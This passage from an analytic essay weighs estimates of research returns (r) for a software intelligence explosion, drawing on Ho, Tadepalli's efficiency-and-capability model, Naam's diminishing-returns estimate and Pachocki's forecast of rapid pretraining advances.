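| 1 | 2-fold | 1 | 6 months |
| 1.2 | 1.8-fold | 0.89 | 3.8 months |
| 2 | 1.4-fold | 0.71 | 1.5 months |

At r = 2, the formula gives infinitely many doublings within the first 21 months, which is impossible. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) points out that such growth requires the time for each cycle of the feedback loop to shrink rapidly towards zero, but GPT-4's training run alone reportedly took about three months. Growth could still be faster than exponential without becoming infinite.

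Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* explains that r is lower when the easy improvements run out quickly or when researchers working in parallel duplicate each other's work. It also treats the initial speed-up from automating research separately from r. This speed-up could make progress several times faster at first, but the pace would then decline if r were below 1. An acceleration like the one METR found at Anthropic therefore doesn't show that r is above 1.

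### Ho's two corrections

Researchers estimate r by dividing the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency by that of research inputs. Tadepalli estimates that research staff at frontier laboratories grows about 2.4-fold a year. If efficiency grows threefold a year, r is ln 3 / ln 2.4, or about 1.3. The published central estimates of r that Tadepalli lists range from 0.83 for chess programs to 1.89 for language models.

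In his essay for Epoch AI, Ho notes that some of these estimates rely on the threefold figure, which he now considers too low. Because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, replacing threefold with tenfold would only about double r, from 1.3 to about 2.7. That is less than the several-fold increase Ho says should follow.

His other correction lowers r. The usual calculation attributes all measured progress to research, although part of it came from using known methods with more compute. Forethought's doubling time is about 7 months along the compute frontier and 13 months at constant compute. Reducing the growth rate in that proportion lowers r from 1.3 to 0.7 for a threefold gain, and from 2.7 to 1.4 for a tenfold gain.

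So a forecaster who accepts both corrections gets an r slightly higher than the original 1.3, though the calculation is rough. The 13-month figure comes from pretraining, while Ho's tenfold guess also covers better data and post-training, and nobody has measured well how much the gains from those two depend on scale. If they depend on scale only weakly, AI researchers might make rapid progress just by building better training environments.

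Ho now considers an explosion less likely than he did before he studied the question. He suspects that if methods with huge benefits at constant compute were easy to find, people would already have found more of them. He still gives about a 15% chance to something as extreme as 100,000-fold software progress in a year once AI research is automated.

Forethought also argues that scale dependence could make an explosion more likely. Some methods may become useful only in larger training runs, so nobody could have noticed them in smaller ones. A laboratory training with 10^32 FLOP might then find many improvements out of reach at 10^27. This is possible, but it would make past progress a poor guide to future progress in either direction, leaving forecasters little to calculate with.

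### Cheaper work and harder work

Using a single r means treating research as one quantity, so enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Tadepalli finds this implausible, arguing that no number of first-year computer science students, for example, would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of the first GPT models.

Tadepalli's model divides research into tasks. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is how much AI accomplishes on those tasks per unit of compute. The compute counted is what a laboratory uses to run its AI researchers, not to train them. Getting better at a task AI can already do also counts as efficiency, because the model treats one excellent attempt as equivalent to several adequate ones.

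If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people must still do become a bottleneck. Even with unlimited AI work on the automated tasks, total research R cannot exceed:

R = L·(1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ))

L is what people could do without AI, and α is the automated share of tasks. The elasticity σ measures how easily extra work on one task makes up for less work on another. Tadepalli sets it at 0.61. At that value, unlimited AI work would raise research to 5.9 times what people could do alone if half the tasks were automated, and to about 370 times if 90% were. If σ were zero, so that no task could make up for another, the limits would be 2 times and 10 times, respectively.

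If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same AI workforce over more tasks. Research is then limited to the combined work of the people and that fixed workforce. An explosion therefore requires both kinds of progress, and the version of r for each must be above 1.

For efficiency, Tadepalli averages four estimates. The last column shows what r would be if only that estimate were used.

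| What the estimate measures | Gain per year | Weight | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of running open models at a fixed score, adjusted for cheaper hardware | 3.2-fold | 1/2 | 1.36 |
| Pretraining compute for a fixed loss | 2.7-fold | 1/6 | 1.15 |
| Training compute for a fixed score in image recognition | 2.5-fold | 1/6 | 1.07 |
| Pretraining changes that help equally at every scale | 1.1-fold | 1/6 | 0.10 |

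The weighted average is a gain of 2.5-fold a year, which gives an r of 1.07.

Capability is harder to measure. Anthropic has sorted its own research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI has automated each, but it published only totals. Tadepalli instead starts from METR's measure of the length of task AI can handle, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to compute. Tadepalli then estimates how much research work consists of long tasks, using METR's records of how long people took. These suggest that with each doubling, AI takes over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. Together these figures give an r of 3.45.

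Tadepalli then drew 200,000 random combinations of the inputs from their plausible ranges. Both values of r were above 1 in 49% of them, which Tadepalli stresses is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust result is that efficiency had the lower r in 80% of the combinations, so it is the more likely obstacle. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of combinations with the slowest efficiency progress, and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all five other inputs together.

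The result for efficiency depends heavily on which estimates and inputs are included. The average combines estimates that count scale-dependent gains with estimates that don't, and leaving out the lowest one would raise r to 1.26. Counting the compute used for experiments as a research input would lower r to 0.8. Tadepalli acknowledges that the model leaves out experiment compute, although it could be one of the biggest bottlenecks.

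The 60% figure is also weak, because it comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour would cut the r for capability to 1.4. Setting σ to zero would have about the same effect, and making both changes would reduce r to 0.5. The model also assumes AI never takes over every task, so it cannot represent fully automated research.

### Why the kind of gain matters

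Effective compute is a good basis for forecasts only if gains are quantitative, meaning that more compute could have produced the same result. Ho and Berg estimated that reasoning training improved scores on some benchmarks as much as a roughly tenfold increase in pretraining compute would have. If efficiency triples each year, a gain of that size takes about two years, but this one arrived within months. A forecaster extrapolating from pretraining in early 2024 would therefore have predicted those scores about two years too late. If the gain had been qualitative, no projection of effective compute would have predicted them.

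The boundary also moves if compute stops growing. A developer with a fixed number of chips can't wait for a larger data centre, so even a threefold gain has to come from research.

Tadepalli's distinction between efficiency and capability differs from the one between more of the same and new kinds of ability, since a larger model trained with an old method can often handle harder tasks. But the forecast for capability assumes that each doubling of task length will keep automating the same share of the remaining work. If choosing research directions requires an ability that current methods would not produce at any affordable scale, AI would get cheaper at everything else, but people would still have to choose the directions, and their speed would limit progress. A forecaster who expects an explosion must assume either that no such task exists or that researchers will find a way to train AI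 to do it.

### Naam's estimate

In September 2026 the technology writer Ramez Naam estimated in *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?* that the feedback loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he later called this estimate a tentative calibration.

Naam's main evidence comes from OpenAI, whose researchers used 124 times as many tokens per person as in 2025 but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. If that relationship held, doubling the number of experiments would take about 1,200 times as many tokens. Naam also notes that OpenAI's models completed 80% of research tasks without help only when the tasks would take a person about 15 minutes, while benchmarks suggested they could do so on tasks of several hours. Those figures run to July, and OpenAI's agents had become considerably more reliable on long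 tasks by October.

The estimate depends on these diminishing returns persisting even when AI does all the research. Other forecasters assume much higher returns. By Naam's account, Eth and Davidson assume that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers, and Chan and colleagues (2026) assume that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. In the experiments Naam reviews, adding agents helped a team solve more problems sooner but did much less to help it solve harder ones.

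OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, counts somewhat against this. It took around 10,000 agents 88 hours, though we can't tell from a single run how far a smaller team would have got.

The number of experiments is also a poor measure of research. AI may help people choose better experiments, and a chip shortage may limit how many they can run. But a chip shortage would still support Naam's conclusion, because an automated laboratory with fixed hardware would face it too.

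In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith also lists Naam's argument that progress showed no sign of accelerating. METR's and OpenAI's figures from November have since weakened that argument. But both companies were still adding compute, so neither acceleration shows what would happen if the supply of compute were fixed.

### An avalanche of pretraining advances

Pachocki thinks deep learning research could change as suddenly as mathematics did. In his post for OpenAI, he writes that AI could conceivably bring a great many fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". Dwarkesh Patel, quoted by Smith, also thinks AI research resembles the mathematics current models excel at, because in both, persistence can uncover many results that people have missed.

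This forecast depends on two premises: that researchers have overlooked many valuable ideas, and that AI can recognise them without a very large number of expensive training runs. The history of the field supports the first premise. Pachocki points out that researchers have often missed simple insights for years, and the Chinchilla correction is a good example.

The same example counts against the second premise, because Kaplan's mistake became a serious problem only at large scale. A computer can check a mathematical proof with little computation, but a method that works well in a small model may fail in a large one. Pachocki acknowledges that deep learning relies more on experiments than mathematics does. Even on the NanoGPT speedrun, where experiments take little compute, the AI agents that METR tested mostly adjusted settings.

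Pachocki's forecast does not require r to be above 1. If AI works through a backlog of missed ideas in 2027, efficiency could rise tenfold within months and then improve more slowly as the remaining ideas become harder to find. In that case, both Pachocki's forecast of an avalanche and Naam's view of the feedback loop would be right.
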